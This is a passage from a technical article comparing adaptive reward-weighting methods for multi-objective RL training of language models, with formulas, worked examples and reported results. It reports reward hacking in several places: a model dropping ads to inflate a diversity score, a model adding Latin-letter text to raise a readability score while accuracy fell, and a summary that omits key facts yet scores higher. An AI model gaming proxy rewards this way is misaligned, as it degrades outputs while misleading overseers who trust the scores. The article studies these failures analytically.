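Finally, training may not find the optimum that the theory describes, which is a stronger reason to doubt fixed weights than the shape of the front. GRPO doesn't maximize the weighted sum, because it divides by each group's standard deviation. On hard prompts in Li and colleagues' small model, GRPO ended at the auxiliary behavior even with weights that gave the primary behavior a higher weighted sum.

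### Following gradients

One of the two methods that Lu, Wang and colleagues propose keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest version of the model extends the front found so far. This should have no effect under standard GRPO, because a common factor cancels out of the advantages. In one of their GRPO comparisons, accuracy was nonetheless 85.0% with the multiplier and 83.2% without it, a difference that is probably due to chance variation between runs.

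The other method does change the weights. For each component i, it computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in parameter space that raises the component fastest, and then

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)
new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × exp(c × Iᵢ)

where c is a step size. A component gains weight if its own gradient is large or if raising it also raises the others.

They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics, with yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the best versions saved during training averaged 83.6% accuracy, used 650 tokens per response and scored 0.98 for clarity. Three fixed weightings reached 83.0–83.6% accuracy, used 831–861 tokens and scored 0.95–0.96 for clarity.

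The equally weighted run did worse on all three measures, so it had stopped short of the front. A dent in the front would not explain that, so the result isn't evidence of one. The training setup may matter as much as the weights. In the paper's other experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule, a fixed weighting that emphasised conciseness and clarity reached almost the same result (83.7%, 650 tokens and 0.97).

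### Following the rate of improvement

Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, reduce the weight of any component that is rising quickly. Their method, AW-GRPO, fits a straight line to each component's recent average scores and uses its slope:

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × exp(−η × slopeᵢ)

Limits on each weight keep the updates stable. If η × slope is 0.2 for readability and 0 for preference, one update changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.45 and 0.55.

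In the main test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote five ads for each of 500 prompts. The rewards were two measures of similarity to a copywriter's text, one measure of diversity among the five ads, and penalties for breaking format rules. AW-GRPO broke the length limit in 34 of 2,500 ads, compared with 50 for GRPO, and its ads were more varied. When the researchers also required certain keywords, the violations were nearly equal, at 72 and 75. A language model that predicted which ad people would click picked GRPO's ads 74.8% of the time without the keyword requirement and AW-GRPO's 72.2% of the time with it. These mixed results don't show that AW-GRPO's ads were better overall.

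Without the format penalties, the model trained with GRPO exploited the diversity score by no longer writing five ads. This was possible because the score was an average over however many ads it wrote. The model trained with AW-GRPO failed to write five on only about 4 of the 500 prompts. AW-GRPO gave diversity an average weight of 0.27, less than it gave either similarity measure.

### Following spread

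In June 2026, He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, proposed setting each weight from the component's *coefficient of variation*, its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch:

wᵢ = CVᵢ / (CV₁ + … + CVₙ)

The idea is that the model can learn more from a component on which responses still differ, while differences on a nearly constant component are mostly noise. If readability has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and preference has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10, their coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) are 0.05 and 0.20. Scaling these to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

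This rule can worsen the imbalance between components. In the earlier example, the standard deviations were 0.20 for readability and 0.05 for preference. If both means are 0.6 and the batch varies as much as each group does, the rule gives readability a weight of 0.8 and preference a weight of 0.2, the reverse of the hand-corrected weights. Under sum-then-normalise with uncorrelated scores, the influence of preference falls from 0.24 to 0.06. Adding a constant to a score also changes its weight, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

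On tool calling, the method raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% under GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% under GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.0 points. These figures are averages over repeated evaluations, with no reported variation between training runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The method's clearest advantage is speed, as it added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the gradient method of Lu, Wang and colleagues added 159–189%.

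He and colleagues also trained the smaller model to summarise Reddit posts. A language model scored each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and from 0 to 10 for conciseness. The combined score rose from 18.2 to 18.8 under GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 under GDPO.

### Following the distance to the maximum

SA-MRPO, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* in August 2026, normalises each component separately and then multiplies its weight by

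(1 − s)^γ

where s is how far the component's average has risen from its minimum (0) to its maximum (1). If readability averages 0.9 and preference 0.6, then γ = 1 gives factors of 0.1 and 0.4, so preference counts four times as much.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for short ones. The table gives average accuracy on four tests, with two or three training runs per method:

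| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO leads SAW by 2.5 points, but the standard deviations between runs are about 2 points, so it is uncertain which is better. Both were more accurate than GDPO, but their answers were about 75% longer than GDPO's. A lower fixed weight on length might have produced the same trade-off, but the paper reports no such run. On AIME, the hardest of the four tests, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 28.3% even with SA-MRPO.

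The developer still has to choose a fixed number, the exponent γ, in place of the old one, but γ lets the balance shift as training proceeds. Raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased the average correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899.

### When a score is being exploited

All four rules respond to how scores behave during training. None checks whether raising a score still helps readers, which can change as the model learns.

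Summaries A and D from that discussion show what can go wrong. D, which leaves out the dose and the patients, scores higher than the accurate A on both readability (1.00 against 0.60) and preference (0.72 against 0.70). Suppose the model used to write only summaries like A, and half are now like D. Starting from equal weights, with the step sizes of the first two rules set to 1 for illustration and the slopes taken as the total change so far, the rules give:

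| Rule | What it follows | Readability, preference | Readability, preference, accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | Size and agreement of gradients | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.29, 0.32, 0.39 |
| AW-GRPO | Recent rate of improvement | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.25, 0.31, 0.44 |
| SAW | Spread relative to the mean | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.28, 0.02, 0.71 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | Distance to the maximum | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.21, 0.31, 0.48 |

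With only the two original scores, the gradient method and SAW move weight towards readability, the score that D exploits most. The other two methods move weight away from it, but every pair of weights in the table still reinforces D, because D also has the higher preference score.

The last column adds an accuracy check that gives A 0.9 and D 0.2. All four rules then raise the weight on accuracy, so changing weights can help when some component detects the damage. SA-MRPO still slightly favors D, because it normalises first and the combined weight on readability and preference is 0.52. The gradient method depends on the gap between the two accuracy scores. If D scored 0.6 for accuracy, the other two gradients would outweigh the check's, and the method would lower the weight on accuracy.

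SA-MRPO has a further weakness when a score's nominal maximum isn't worth reaching. If summaries of dense papers can't score above 0.6 for readability without losing content, the rule still treats the remaining 0.4 as room for improvement. Wang, Chen and colleagues recognise that such room may not be usable.

The tests give little evidence about proxy rewards that a model learns to exploit. Lu, Wang and colleagues evaluated their models with the same kind of simple rules that supplied the rewards. In the Reddit test, the same language model judged the summaries during and after training, so a model that had learned to exploit that judge would have appeared to improve. The tool-calling and mathematics tests had reference answers, but they didn't include a score that the model could raise by doing the task badly in a way the other rewards didn't detect.

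Wang, Chen and colleagues deliberately corrupted a reward by setting the length reward to zero for a random 30% of responses. In single runs, correctness fell by 5.9 points under GDPO, 2.3 under SAW and 2.1 under SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75. But the model couldn't learn to exploit these errors, because they didn't depend on anything it could usefully control.

The closest test is Ichihara and Jinnai's experiment on translation into easy Japanese, which uses the readability score that rewards non-Japanese text. GRPO raised this score from 0.70 to 0.86, in one case by adding a version of the translation in Latin letters, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.63. AW-GRPO reached 0.80 for readability and kept accuracy at 0.66, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations 74.5% of the time. AW-GRPO's weighting rule worked because the exploited score also rose fastest. A score that the model exploited slowly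 would have kept most of its weight, and if the model stopped exploiting a score, the score would fall and the rule would raise its weight again.

The average weights in the AW-GRPO translation runs were 0.69 for accuracy and 0.31 for readability. Ichihara and Jinnai didn't train a model with those weights held fixed, so the improvement may have come from giving readability less weight overall rather than from changing the weights during training.
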